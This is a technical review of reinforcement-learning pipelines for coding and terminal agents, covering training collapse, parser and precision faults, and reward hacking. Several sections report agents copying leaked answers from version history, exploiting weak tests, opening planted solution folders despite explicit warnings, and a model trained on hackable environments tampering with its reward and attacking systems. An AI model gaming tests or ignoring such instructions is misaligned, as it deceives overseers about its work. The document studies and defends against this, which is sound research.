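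In Bandit, the agent had to choose between options with uncertain rewards. It reasoned about them in varied ways early in training, but later repeated the same phrases. The team calls this an "Echo Trap". The trainer reinforces a pattern that earned reward, so the policy produces more of it, and the next batch contains fewer alternatives to learn from.

To counter this, Wang and colleagues trained only on the tasks whose rewards varied most between rollouts. In a third game, Frozen Lake, PPO remained stable for about 100 steps without this filter and for about 140 when they kept the top 75% of tasks. When they kept only the top half, training no longer collapsed. GRPO benefited less. TMAX uses a milder version of this filter, discarding zero-variance groups.

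The TMAX team used such a filter and still saw collapses, so repetitive training data is unlikely to be the full explanation on terminal tasks. The later studies added numerical and infrastructure causes that are easy to overlook in a small game. Token errors have little room to accumulate in a rollout of five short turns, and a simulated game doesn't run out of disk space. The *RAGEN* explanation may still apply to terminal agents, but a team should measure the mismatch and check the sandboxes before attributing a collapse to the policy.

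### Which measurements give early warning?

*RAGEN* compares the timing of several signals. The table gives the approximate training steps for its PPO runs.

| Game | Spread of rewards within groups | Average reward | First spikes in the gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at 40 | Collapses at 90 | 90 |
| Bandit | Reaches its lowest point at 70 | Peaks at 120 | 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses at 10 | Collapses at 10 | 110 |

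The spread of rewards gave about 50 steps of warning of collapse in two games and none in the third. Recovery was unlikely by the time the gradient norm spiked, so Wang and colleagues treat the spike as confirmation of a collapse.

The spread of rewards also falls in healthy runs. The standard deviation of pass-or-fail rewards is 0.50 when the policy succeeds half the time and 0.22 when it succeeds 95% of the time. In Frozen Lake, performance was close to its best when the spread dropped. A falling spread is therefore more worrying if the average reward isn't rising.

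Entropy can also change before reward falls. In the *RAGEN* runs, it declined steadily during successful training and rose quickly or moved erratically around a collapse. But the later *RAGEN-2* experiments showed that some failures can't be detected from entropy, and in the CANOPY runs entropy tracked test scores less closely than training reward did.

For terminal tasks, the gap between the two programs' log-probabilities is probably the most useful metric to add. It gave some warning of the collapse that Du and colleagues describe. In TMAX, spikes in the gap appeared within the first 100 steps, long before runs usually collapsed, but the paper doesn't show that runs with more spikes were more likely to collapse.

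Both the average gap and the largest gap are worth recording, because an average over millions of tokens can hide a few extreme gaps. Yang and colleagues warn that dividing by the number of small batches instead of the number of tokens can inflate the average a thousandfold.

Larger policy changes can widen the total gap, so a slow rise is not necessarily a fault. To isolate the mismatch, the trainer can recompute the probabilities with the exact weights that generated the rollout. If the gap still grows with the weights matched, the cause is in the software or the arithmetic.

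Average reward is a late sign of collapse, and it can stay flat while the model is still improving. In T1's main run, it stayed between 0.34 and 0.36 for the last 60 steps. Over roughly the same period, the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from about 57% to 64%, or six more tasks out of 89. The improvement was probably real, because repeated tests of one checkpoint varied by only about three tasks. A team that watched only the reward might have stopped the run too early.

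## Arctic-SWE: testing a training pipeline by overfitting 160 tasks

Discovering a collapse that starts after 300 steps takes a lot of compute in a full training run, so *Arctic-SWE*, from the data company Snowflake and three universities, first looked for collapses on a small scale. It trained its model repeatedly on 160 tasks that the model could already solve some of the time, and checked whether reward rose close to 100% and stayed there.

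Engineers run a similar test in supervised training. They deliberately overfit the model to a handful of examples, and if it never learns to reproduce them, they look for a bug. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has no equally routine check.

The tasks come from R2E-Gym, a collection of repository-repair problems. The agent works on them with a shell and a file-editing tool. The team kept tasks that a 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of four attempts. Each update used five rollouts on each of 32 tasks, so an epoch (one pass through all 160 tasks) took about five updates.

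### Two public recipes and three rounds of repairs

| Training recipe | Reward on the 160 tasks | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Public asynchronous recipe (Prime-RL) | About 70% | Collapsed by epoch 11 |
| Public synchronous recipe (SkyRL) | About 70% | Fell to 36%, then recovered |
| Malformed rollouts end with zero reward | 74.5% | Collapsed from epoch 42 |
| The same, plus a check of the raw tokens | About 80%, with a peak of 87.3% | No collapse |
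| The same, plus system fixes | 93.0% in epochs 100–150, 95.8% in epochs 200–230 | No collapse |

The team adapted an example recipe from each of two public training frameworks, Prime-RL and SkyRL, to its own model and tasks. The 70% includes tasks the model could already solve, because the team did not remove the ones the model solved every time.

In the SkyRL run, the share of rollouts that ended in a submission fell from 96% to 61% at update 29. If unsubmitted work scored zero and submitted work passed as often as before, reward would have dropped from 70% to about 44%, so missing submissions could explain most of the fall. The mismatch between the inference engine and the trainer stayed low, so it is an unlikely cause. Snowflake's summary of the work gives two updates as the length of the fall, but the paper gives that as the time to recover.

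The team argues that instability of this kind would also limit training on a large dataset. Suppose the policy learns unsolved tasks at a rate *g* and loses solved ones at a rate *d*. Its success rate then levels off at

$$q_* = \frac{g}{g+d}$$

A plateau of 80% means that the policy loses tasks at a quarter of the rate at which it learns them. If such tasks make up half of a larger dataset, the same 20% shortfall on them lowers the average reward by 10 points. The argument is suggestive, but it assumes that both rates stay roughly the same when the policy sees each task much less often. The formula also describes only a plateau, and two of the recipes collapsed instead.

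### How malformed commands earn reward

The parser faults in the *CoTrace* section stopped valid commands from running, but a parser can also cause problems by accepting malformed output. The model has to put its reasoning and its tool call inside particular tags. If it leaves out a closing tag, many parsers add the tag and run the command. But the trainer usually updates the model on the tokens it originally produced, so if the rollout passes, all of those tokens become more likely, including the malformed ones.

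The team fed 13 deliberately malformed turns through the training software of four public frameworks. Prime-RL still ran a command for 8 of them, and the frameworks slime and miles each did so for 10. Only 10 of the flaws were possible in SkyRL's different command format, and it ran a command for 7 of those. None of the four penalised the flaws. The parsers repaired some turns in ways that changed the command. When a call gave the same parameter two values, first a command to list files and then one to delete a directory, the parsers kept the second, which deleted the directory.

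If a forgiving parser keeps a flaw in the calls from affecting the outcome, the flaw will be about as common in failed rollouts as in successful ones, and the positive and negative advantages will roughly cancel. Training then doesn't necessarily favour malformed calls, but it no longer discourages them either, so a chance drift towards the flaw can continue until the parser can't repair the calls. That would explain how a run can look healthy for dozens of epochs before it collapses.

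The team's first fix ended a rollout with zero reward as soon as the agent produced an invalid format, repeated a tool call or ran out of its budget. It also required the agent to submit its work with an exact command. With this fix, the run reached the 74.5% plateau. However, the software checked each call only after the parser had repaired it, so 6 of the 13 malformed turns still passed. Format problems appeared as the run began to collapse. The second fix also checked the raw tokens and rejected all 13 malformed turns.

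Under strict checking, a zero for one bad tag also penalises every sensible command before it. If 1% of turns are malformed, 39% of 50-turn rollouts will contain at least one. The team notes that *SkyRL-Agent* trained successfully with hints that helped the agent recover, and it doesn't claim that every project should use its strict rule. During evaluation, the team's own harness returns an explanation of the error and lets the agent continue.

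Output format also failed first in two studies of other tool-using agents. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) found that malformed control tokens spread through the output during a collapse, although the model kept some of its ability to use the tools. Supervised training on tool-use examples before reinforcement learning stabilised a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model still collapsed occasionally.

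In *Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026), an agent earned reward for using different types of tools, with nothing to keep its format stable. It answered 32.2% of questions correctly at step 100. By step 150 its search tags were appearing inside its reasoning, by step 200 its calls no longer parsed, and by step 250 its accuracy was close to zero. A KL penalty five times as strong kept training stable beyond step 400. Strengthening the penalty may be gentler than ending rollouts, but it also limits changes unrelated to format.

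### Repairs to the inference engines

With the raw-token check, training was stable but stuck at about 80%. The team then made three changes to the software that generates rollouts.

The first concerned numerical precision. The model, Qwen3.5, has recurrent layers, which keep a running summary of the text and update it at every token. The trainer computes this summary in large blocks at 32-bit precision. By default, the inference engine stored it in a 16-bit format after every token, so the engine rounded it 50,000 times in a 50,000-token rollout, and each error carried over into the next summary. The team kept the summary at 32-bit precision in the engine too. It also used 32-bit precision for the parameter that controls how quickly each layer discards old information, because small updates to that parameter can disappear when the trainer rounds it to 16 bits.

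To measure the mismatch, the team takes the importance ratio *ω* of each token and averages

$$\omega - \ln \omega - 1$$

over all tokens. The result is zero if the two programs agree. It fell from about 0.0003 to 0.00012, with no loss of speed. For small differences, that corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.4% in a token's probability before the change and 1.5% after it.

The team had missed this source of error in an earlier audit, which compared the two programs on 2.3 million recorded tokens with identical weights. This is normally a good way to separate mismatch from the effects of learning. But the inference engine processed each recorded sequence in bulk, so the audit didn't reproduce the rounding that occurs when the engine generates one token at a time. A team that runs this comparison should use the probabilities that the engine recorded during generation.

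The second change was to rebuild the inference engine's cache, which stores its calculations for earlier tokens, after every weight update. In asynchronous training, the weights can change in the middle of a rollout, and the engine would otherwise combine the new weights with results from the old ones. In a test with histories of about 32,000 tokens, caches that were ten updates old altered the next-token probabilities 5.7 times as much as ordinary numerical noise. The effect in training was probably smaller, because the team never trained on rollouts more than eight updates old.

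The third change was to balance the load across the six inference engines. A router had tied each rollout to one engine so that the rollout could reuse that engine's cache, without accounting for how busy the engines were. At one point, one engine had 186 requests while the others had eight. Rollouts on the busy engine fell so far behind that the trainer discarded their whole groups as too old. At update 200 of an existing run, the team began assigning each group to the least busy engine. Discarded rollouts fell from 27 to 0.8 per update, the average age of the training data fell from 3.1 to 2.0 updates, and the time per update fell from 22 to 11.6 minutes.

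The team didn't measure how much each change contributed to the rise from 80% to 96%. But when it added all the system fixes to the earlier recipes, both the Prime-RL recipe and the one with only the first format check still collapsed. The system fixes were therefore not enough to prevent collapse without the raw-token check.

In another rerun, the raw-token recipe stayed below 60% with the system fixes in place, but the paper describes the recipe that reached 96% as the same combination. If the two runs really had the same settings, results vary greatly from run to run.

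### From 160 tasks to thousands

The team then trained on all 3,606 R2E-Gym tasks. The model's score on 483 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified rose from 47.4% to 62.0% after 340 updates, but by update 500 it had fallen to the mid-to-high 50s. The 62.0% is probably a little too high, because the team used the same tasks to choose the best checkpoint.

It also changed individual settings and repeated the full-data training. The table gives the average score over matching checkpoints. The team treats differences below about two points as noise.

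| Setting in the recipe | Alternative | Score with the recipe's setting | Score with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| No length penalty | Penalty on input tokens and turns | 51.9% | 45.4% |
| No length penalty | Penalty on input tokens, output tokens and turns | 51.9% | 42.6% |
| Loss averaged over all tokens | Loss averaged per rollout | 52.6% | 49.2% |
| Forgetting parameter in 32-bit precision | 16-bit precision | 55.8% | 53.6% |
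| Advantages not divided by the standard deviation | Divided | 51.9% | 50.2% |
| Tokens with an importance ratio above 2 ignored | Ratio capped at 2 | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| Rollouts up to 8 updates old | Up to 4 updates old | 53.2% | 53.8% |

Pu and colleagues also got a worse result when they averaged the loss per rollout, which gives each token in a long rollout less weight than each token in a short one. The comparison of age limits is weak evidence about how much staleness is safe, because in related runs the higher limit raised the average age of the rollouts only from 2.3 to 2.4 updates.

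#### A length penalty that ended in collapse

The length penalty did the most damage, though it looked helpful at first. With a penalty on input tokens and turns, the score reached 60.0% at update 250 but fell to 20.3% within the next 100 updates. With output tokens penalised too, the score was down to 8.4% by update 500.

The likely reason is that a length penalty can reinforce giving up. Suppose all eight rollouts on a hard task fail. Seven use their full 100 turns and lose 0.1 points each, while one quits after two turns and loses 0.002. Without the penalty, the group would have no effect on training. With it, the rollout that quit gets an advantage of +0.09 and the others get −0.01. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the advantage of the rollout that quit becomes +2.65, however small the penalty is.

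The team describes this incentive but doesn't show that it caused the collapse. Some runs with length penalties did well. An earlier version of the recipe, which differed in its penalty and several other settings, reached 61.4% at update 500. *FrogNano*, a project that trained the same base model, reached 61.5% with a penalty that applied only to successful rollouts, which gives a failing agent no reason to quit early.

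#### Forgetting that the reward curve hid

The other failure appeared when the team trained on 7,500 tasks selected from three datasets. Whenever all eight rollouts on a task succeeded, the team retired the task and never trained on it again. This saves computing time, but the remaining tasks get harder, so average reward can fall even when the policy is improving. To correct for this, the team counted every retired task as solved:

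$$\tilde r = \frac{m + (D-m)\,\bar r}{D}$$

Here *D* is the total number of tasks, *m* is the number retired, and *r̄* is the average reward on the rest.

Between steps 250 and 450, this adjusted reward fell only slightly, from 0.636 to 0.614. Over the same period, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 64.2% to 55.6%. By step 450, the team had retired 48% of the tasks, and the formula gave the model full marks for all of them.

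The team then retested a sample of the retired tasks. Average reward on them was about 0.95 at step 350, so the model had mastered most of them, but the average was down to 0.85 at step 500. If the formula used 0.95 for retired tasks at step 250 and 0.85 at step 450, the adjusted reward would fall from 0.62 to 0.54, a drop of about 12%, which is close to the 13% drop in the benchmark score.

Some of this loss again came from format problems. On the R2E-Gym tasks, malformed or cut-off output ended 28 of 1,200 rollouts, up from 3. These rollouts scored −1 in this experiment, so they could account for about 4 of the 10 points lost.

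A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the same tasks forgot almost nothing, with a change of at most 0.013 in any of the three datasets. The team suspects that the smaller model lacked the capacity to keep old skills while it learned the hardest tasks. Whatever the cause, retired tasks need regular rechecks. One early recheck may not be enough, because the team found no sign of forgetting at update 250 of the run that used only R2E-Gym.

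### What passing and failing mean

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar test on mathematics problems in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. They kept 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time, and counted a method as passing if training accuracy settled above a high threshold, such as 95%. GRPO peaked at 73% in one training framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. A basic algorithm reached about 99% when they switched both the trainer and the inference engine from bfloat16 to FP16, which is also a 16-bit format but represents numbers more precisely over a narrower range.

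Arctic-SWE concludes that failing the test is strong evidence of a badly designed algorithm, but that passing doesn't guarantee a good one. Its own results suggest that failure is weaker evidence than that, because the same algorithms stopped failing when the number format changed. A failure shows that something in the pipeline is wrong, but finding it requires other measurements.

Results with the learning rule CISPO support the same reading. CISPO weights each token by its importance ratio, up to a cap. In the paper that introduced DPPO, Qi and colleagues tried CISPO on mathematics problems, and it collapsed. *Arctic-SWE* used a variant that ignores tokens above the cap, and its full recipe stayed at about 96%. The two experiments also differed in model, tasks and numerical precision, so they don't show which learning rule is better.

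The overfitting test can miss several problems. It measures reward on familiar tasks, so a policy can pass by memorising the 160 repairs, exploiting weak tests or finding leaked answers. It also can't show whether a policy forgets retired tasks, because it keeps repeating every task. The model whose score fell from 62.0% to the 50s was trained with a recipe built on the one that passed. The paper reports no full-data runs with the recipes that failed, so it is unclear how well the test predicts results on a larger dataset.

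The test also requires many rollouts. At 800 per epoch, 230 epochs take 184,000, over four times the 43,520 that the full-data run needed to reach its best checkpoint. Stopping at epoch 40 would reduce the total to 32,000, but the recipe that collapsed from epoch 42 would then have looked stable, and its only visible problem would have been a plateau that was too low.

Verma recommends starting with a check that takes far fewer resources: training on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that each have a single numerical answer. In Verma's run, accuracy rose quickly and levelled off at 94–95%. This check can show that the trainer learns from correct rewards, but it would not have exposed the permissive parser because it involves no sandbox or tool calls.

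## Faulty tests and leaked answers: reward that rises while tasks go unsolved

A policy can pass the overfitting test by reward hacking, without making a single real repair. This failure is the hardest to see on a reward curve because the run looks successful. Reward rises, all eight attempts pass in more groups, and training need not collapse. The rising reward encourages engineers to keep training, whereas a flat curve would lead them to look for a fault.

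Reward can rise while tasks go unsolved because of two faults in the tasks. Weak tests accept wrong solutions, and leaked answers let the policy copy a correct solution instead of working one out. Each fault needs its own fix, because a copied solution passes any sound test, and removing leaked answers doesn't make weak tests stricter. Tests can also reject correct solutions, which usually keeps reward low but can make cheating the only way to earn it.

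Unlike random sandbox errors, a weak test accepts the same shortcut every time, so the policy can learn to repeat it.

### Tests that accept a wrong repair

Dataset builders usually check that a repair task's tests fail on the original code and pass after the reference repair. This shows that the tests distinguish those two versions, but not that they give the right result for the many other repairs an agent might write.

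*Arctic-SWE* examined 21,099 tasks from three public collections, of which 17,861 passed this standard check. It then gave an AI agent the issue (the problem description), the tests, the reference repair and a shell. The agent tried to write plausible but wrong repairs and correct repairs that differed from the reference, then scored them with the program that assigns reward in training.

| Result of the audit | Tasks | Share |
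|---|---|---|
| Tests accept a wrong repair | 5,351 | 30.0% |
| Tests reject a correct repair | 3,143 | 17.6% |
| Tests check something other than the issue | 885 | 5.0% |
| Reference repair doesn't fully fix the issue | 926 | 5.2% |
| Other errors | 56 | 0.3% |
| Usable, including 1,233 with a rewritten issue | 7,500 | 42.0% |

One task was to rename a library's EnumMeta class to EnumType, to match the same change in Python. The agent added one line that made EnumType a second name for the old class, without renaming anything. All 20 tests passed, because they check little more than whether the new name can be imported.

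That example is fairly mild, since many users of the library would never notice the difference. In another task, the agent must repair a function that should invert black-and-white images. The only relevant test calls the function without checking the result, so a version that returns the image unchanged gets full reward.

Weak tests were most common in Scale-SWE, at 35.5% of tasks, compared with 21.8% in SWE-rebench. An AI system wrote each Scale-SWE issue from the tests, which helps ensure that the issue mentions everything the tests require. But only running wrong repairs can show whether they would also pass.

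Terminal tasks have similar weaknesses. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), three frontier models tried to pass 1,860 terminal tasks without solving them and succeeded on 409 (22%).

These rates depend on which model writes the patches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, tested 49 repair tasks and found that 22.4% accepted a wrong patch from one Claude model and 57.8% accepted one from a newer model. The paper counts a patch as wrong if it behaves differently from the reference on some input, even if it fixes the issue.

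An agent that isn't trying to cheat earns false rewards less often. Rajan also examined 873 successful rollouts from the data used to train an open coding agent, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the repairs wrong, compared with 5.4% in a second dataset. Both datasets were for imitation, so they show how often tests pass wrong work before reinforcement learning can make it more common.

### Why mastering fewer tasks went with better transfer

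The Arctic-SWE team tested whether better tasks produce a better model. One experiment compared training on the 7,500 usable tasks with training on 7,500 tasks that had passed only the standard check, most of which the audit had rejected. The other compared training on 4,889 tasks with weak tests with training on the same tasks after an AI agent had strengthened the tests. Mastered tasks are those the trainer retired after the model solved them in eight out of eight attempts.

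| Training data | Tasks mastered by step 250 | Score on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Usable tasks | 35.3% | Ahead by 1.3 to 7.5 points at all five checkpoints |
| Tasks that passed only the standard check | 23.8% | |
| Strengthened tests | 29.0% | 59.1% at step 200 |
| Original tests on the same tasks | 40.9% | At most 55.5% through step 350 |

With the original tests, the model appeared to master about 580 more tasks but did worse on new ones. Suppose three of eight rollouts repair a bug properly and five use a shortcut. All eight pass the original tests, so every advantage is zero and the trainer retires the task. Only the three real repairs pass stronger tests. Each repair then gets an advantage of +0.63, each shortcut gets −0.38, and the task stays in training. Weak tests can therefore do harm without directly reinforcing a shortcut, because they lead the trainer to remove tasks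 the model still needs to learn.

Snowflake describes the whole gap in mastery as false, but the paper's claim is more cautious. The two models were trained with different rewards, so the gap doesn't measure how many successes were false. Some of the stronger tests may also reject correct repairs. The team confirmed that every strengthened test set still accepted the reference repair and rejected the original code, but it checked only 20 tasks to make sure a known shortcut no longer passed.

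In the first experiment, the better model mastered more tasks, so the number of mastered tasks can't show which training data is better. The held-out score identified the better data both times. Most of the team's comparisons use a single training run, so the smallest lead is weak evidence.

Weak tests may matter less on simpler problems. Rajan cites a preregistered experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, in which leaky tests changed the held-out score by only 0.20 points.

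### How a leaked answer spread from 5% to 99% of rollouts

A repository's version history records every change to its code. To create a repair task, dataset builders return the code to its state before the repair. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that careless preparation can leave later changes in the history. The agent can then find the reference repair there without internet access.

In one Arctic-SWE run with a 9-billion-parameter model, nobody had removed this later history. The share of rollouts that searched it rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. The team estimates that the searches raised average reward by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

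Reinforcement learning amplifies a rare shortcut because it compares rollouts with each other. If a share *x* of rollouts uses the shortcut, and they earn *d* more reward on average than the rest, the average advantage of a shortcut rollout is

$$\bar A_{\text{shortcut}} = (1-x)\,d$$

Suppose a fraction *x* of rollouts use a shortcut, and these earn *d* more reward on average than the others. If the trainer subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, then with *x* = 5% and *d* = 0.30, the average advantage is +0.285 for shortcut rollouts and −0.015 for the others. The shortcut's advantage shrinks as it spreads but never becomes negative, so nothing in the reward pushes the policy away from the shortcut.

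The shortcut can spread even if it is rare at first. At a rate of 5%, about a third of groups of eight contain at least one rollout that uses it, if rollouts are independent. On a task that the policy can't otherwise solve, that rollout may be the group's only success and so determine the entire update. The rise from 5% to 99% also requires only small steps. It multiplied the odds of a search by about 1,900, which is an increase of about 4% per step if spread evenly over 190 steps.

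The untrained model's behaviour would have given little warning. When the team left the history and the internet open during an evaluation, a 9-billion-parameter model used these shortcuts much less than a 27-billion-parameter one. The larger model used them in 19 of 60 attempts and solved 39 tasks, compared with 30 when the team closed both routes. The shortcuts added only nine successes, so the model could probably have solved about half of those 19 tasks without them. The rise in score therefore understates how often the model relied on leaked answers.

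Searching the history doesn't always help. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the agent searched it in about 21% of rollouts, and their success rate was slightly below the baseline. In about 4% of rollouts, the agent retrieved a solution from elsewhere, and their success rate was roughly 12 points above the baseline. Counting suspicious commands can therefore overstate the number of unearned rewards.

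Other projects had similar leaks. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that agents found the finished code in the history or downloaded it. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents also copied it from leftover build files and duplicate source folders. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) explains how build files can leak the answer. If the task builders compile the project with the reference repair applied, the compiled output may still contain the answer after they restore the old source code.

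The usual remedy is to delete the later history and block the network, but this can fail silently too. The Arctic-SWE clean-up was designed to let a rollout continue if one of its steps failed. In an earlier run, the team discovered only after 240 training steps that the clean-up was missing. The team now checks directly that no references to later versions remain. *One to More, More to One* (2026) is stricter and discards any rollout whose clean-up fails.

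### Tests that reject correct work

The audit found 3,143 tasks whose tests reject a correct repair. In one, a program's help text omitted an option. The agent added the option to the text, and the program displayed it as requested in the issue. The reward was still zero because the test also required an internal function to return the text instead of printing it, a requirement that was not in the issue.

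Tasks whose tests reject correct solutions look too hard for the model on a reward curve. They can make up a large share of the tasks that models fail. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified that found this flaw in at least 59.4% of them.

Tests that are too strict can also reward cheating. Suppose seven agents repair a bug correctly in a way the tests don't accept, while the eighth writes code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The eighth gets an advantage of +0.88, and each correct repair gets −0.13. Reward then rises as the policy learns to cheat.

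### Why Anthropic discarded three days of training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that reward hacking has disrupted the company's model training. In February 2026, Anthropic rolled back three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview after its engineers noticed unusual text in the model's output.

The model addressed notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned one. It had apparently learned the habit on tasks whose prompts did include a reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The engineers resumed training from a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the training environments to keep the model from relearning them.

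Both signs appeared in the text of the rollouts. The company published no reward curves, so it isn't clear whether they showed anything unusual or how much reward the model had earned this way. The account covers reinforcement learning in general, not only terminal tasks.

By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April, it stopped changing its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration.

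The company also trained a large model on 80 environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulated tests, the model tampered with its own reward and attacked computer systems to complete tasks, behaving worse than it had before this training. The experiment suggests that the effects of reward hacking can extend well beyond the tasks where a model learned it. Because the company deliberately chose faulty environments, the experiment doesn't show how much damage a few of them would do in an ordinary run.

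### Planted answers in Terminal-Bench

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measured how readily agents use leaked answers by adding a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. A monitoring program recorded every time an agent opened one of these files, so the measurement needed no judge. The method comes from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which applied it to text games.

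They tested five models with no warning and with four increasingly specific warnings. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
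| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, the most general warning cut the rate roughly in half, and more specific warnings brought it close to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files more often with the general warning than with no warning, although the 12-point difference could be chance, since each task was run only once. It also opened them in 14 of 86 runs after being explicitly told not to read the folder.

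The rates without a warning are harder to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe the folder's note as telling agents not to explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for, so an agent that read the files may not have disobeyed any instruction. In one run, Claude Opus 5 wrote in its final report that it had used the files and offered to redo the task without them.

The study tested finished models and did not train any, so its implications for training are indirect. A general warning is easy to add to training prompts, but even the lowest rate with that warning, 11.8%, is more than twice the starting rate of history searches in the Arctic-SWE run. If a smaller policy started at a similar rate and the files helped it pass, reinforcement learning would have plenty of examples to amplify. The specific warnings work better, but a team that knows enough about a leak to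 write one could remove the leak instead.

Agents accessed the files more often on harder tasks, and in half of the runs where they did, the first access came in the first quarter of the run. If the same is true in training, shortcuts would be most common on the tasks that agents rarely solve honestly, and anyone who checks only the end of a rollout would miss many of them.

### Errors in each method of detection

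Reading rollouts is the best way to find a shortcut that nobody expected, such as Mythos Preview's notes to a reviewer, but a small sample can miss it. If 5% of rollouts use a shortcut, someone who reads 20 at random has a 36% chance of missing it. Reading 60 lowers that chance to 5%.

Human reviewers at Anthropic sometimes dismissed correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training. In *How to Stop Shipping Low-Quality RL Environments (with Examples)*, Auriel W recommends reading rollouts to distinguish model failures from environment failures, and fixing the environment first if its failure rate is above 5%. That threshold may be reasonable for random crashes, but it is too high for a leak, since the history searches also started at about 5%.

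AI judges can read far more rollouts than people can. In the audit of 1,860 terminal tasks, a judge classified 75% of 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. The team manually checked 49 environments with at least one confirmed hack and found no false positives. If those environments were typical, the false-positive rate is probably below about 6%. The check covered only cases the judge had flagged, so it doesn't measure how many hacks the judge missed.

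Judges do worse on subtler questions. When Rajan used one to assess whether a new test would block a known shortcut, it was wrong on 16 of the 42 verdicts that could be checked by running the code. Two AI reviewers also disagreed about which repairs were wrong in the 873 training rollouts. The first identified 60, and the second confirmed 56 of those and added 32.

A patch can be correct even when the agent intended to cheat. When Rajan asked a model for wrong patches without showing it the reference, 28 of the 91 that passed were the same repair as the reference. Running a patch on additional inputs and comparing its behaviour with the reference is more reliable than judging by intent, although a difference may be harmless.

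Planted files avoid these disputes because the monitor records whether the agent accessed them. But an access isn't always a hack, since an agent might open a file during a broad search and never use it. The larger weakness is that the monitor detects only the planted shortcut and misses an agent that exploits a weak test without opening the folder. The measured rates are therefore a lower bound on reward hacking of all kinds.

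How often a model cheats in one kind of trap may not predict how often it cheats in another. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench, where passing means violating the instructions, and the models cheated on 78–100% of tasks. The same models cheated on at most 2% of tasks in another benchmark, EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 accessed the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

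Planted checks could also monitor a model during training. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* proposes adding easily hackable problems to an evaluation set to see when reward hacking emerges, but reports no result yet. These problems need to stay out of the reward, because a policy that loses reward for opening one planted folder may learn only to avoid that folder. Anthropic faced a similar difficulty when it added a monitor to its higher-risk training environments, and modified the monitor so that the model would have no incentive to evade it.

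## Fault-injection experiments: what learning curves show and what they miss

Roth and colleagues could count cheating reliably because they had planted the answers themselves. Researchers can also plant faults in training software. Because they know about every fault they planted, they can count how many a check misses. In most of the cases so far, a team looked for a fault because a run was going badly, so it was unlikely to find one that left the reward curve looking normal.

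Two fault-injection studies used settings close to terminal work. Gou and Lu silently corrupted the data passing between simulated control tasks and the trainer. Wu and colleagues made tools fail with an error message while a language model learned to plan trips.

### Corrupting four control tasks

Gou and Lu used four tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, making a simulated animal run (HalfCheetah), making a one-legged figure hop (Hopper) and pushing an object with a seven-jointed arm (Pusher). At each step, the environment sends an observation, such as the pendulum's angle and speed. The policy chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward. Gou and Lu trained each policy with PPO and changed one kind of value as it passed between the environment and the trainer.

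| What they changed | How they changed it |
|---|---|
| Observation, action, reward, or the last observation of an episode | Replaced it with zeros, the previous step's value or another environment's value, or rounded it to 16 bits |
| Action | Also limited it to half its range |
| End of an episode | Invented it, left it out or reported the wrong kind of ending |
| Whole step | Skipped it and filled in the feedback |

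The combinations make 21 faults, or 23 on Hopper, where an episode can also end in a fall. The dose ranged from one wrong value in a run to every value being wrong. Each pairing of fault and dose ran with three random seeds, which are numbers that fix a run's random choices, such as its starting weights.

The researchers then applied two checks to the learning curve. A run passed the gain threshold if its average return (the total reward in an episode) rose by at least a fixed amount, 500 points on Pendulum. The seed comparison flagged a run if its final return was more than three standard deviations from the average of ten fault-free runs.

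When only some values were wrong, the gain threshold caught at most 10% of runs on any task, and the seed comparison caught at most 21%. On Pendulum, the only fault the gain threshold caught at these lower doses was the invented episode ending. When every value was wrong, the gain threshold caught 33% to 48% of runs, depending on the task. Even then, some faults passed both checks, including a one-step delay in every Pendulum reward, which went undetected in all three runs.

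### Why a fault looks like a new seed

| | Pendulum | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Pusher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in final return after one wrong value | 15 | 85 | 197 | 0.7 |
| Standard deviation between fault-free seeds | 11 | 146 | 259 | 1.9 |
| Change divided by standard deviation | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If final returns follow a normal distribution, two healthy runs with different seeds typically differ by about 0.95 standard deviations. One wrong value therefore moved a run roughly as far as a new seed would. The wrong value slightly changes one update, the altered policy collects different data, and the run drifts away from the one without the fault. Its final return can be higher or lower, so averaging more runs wouldn't necessarily reveal the fault.

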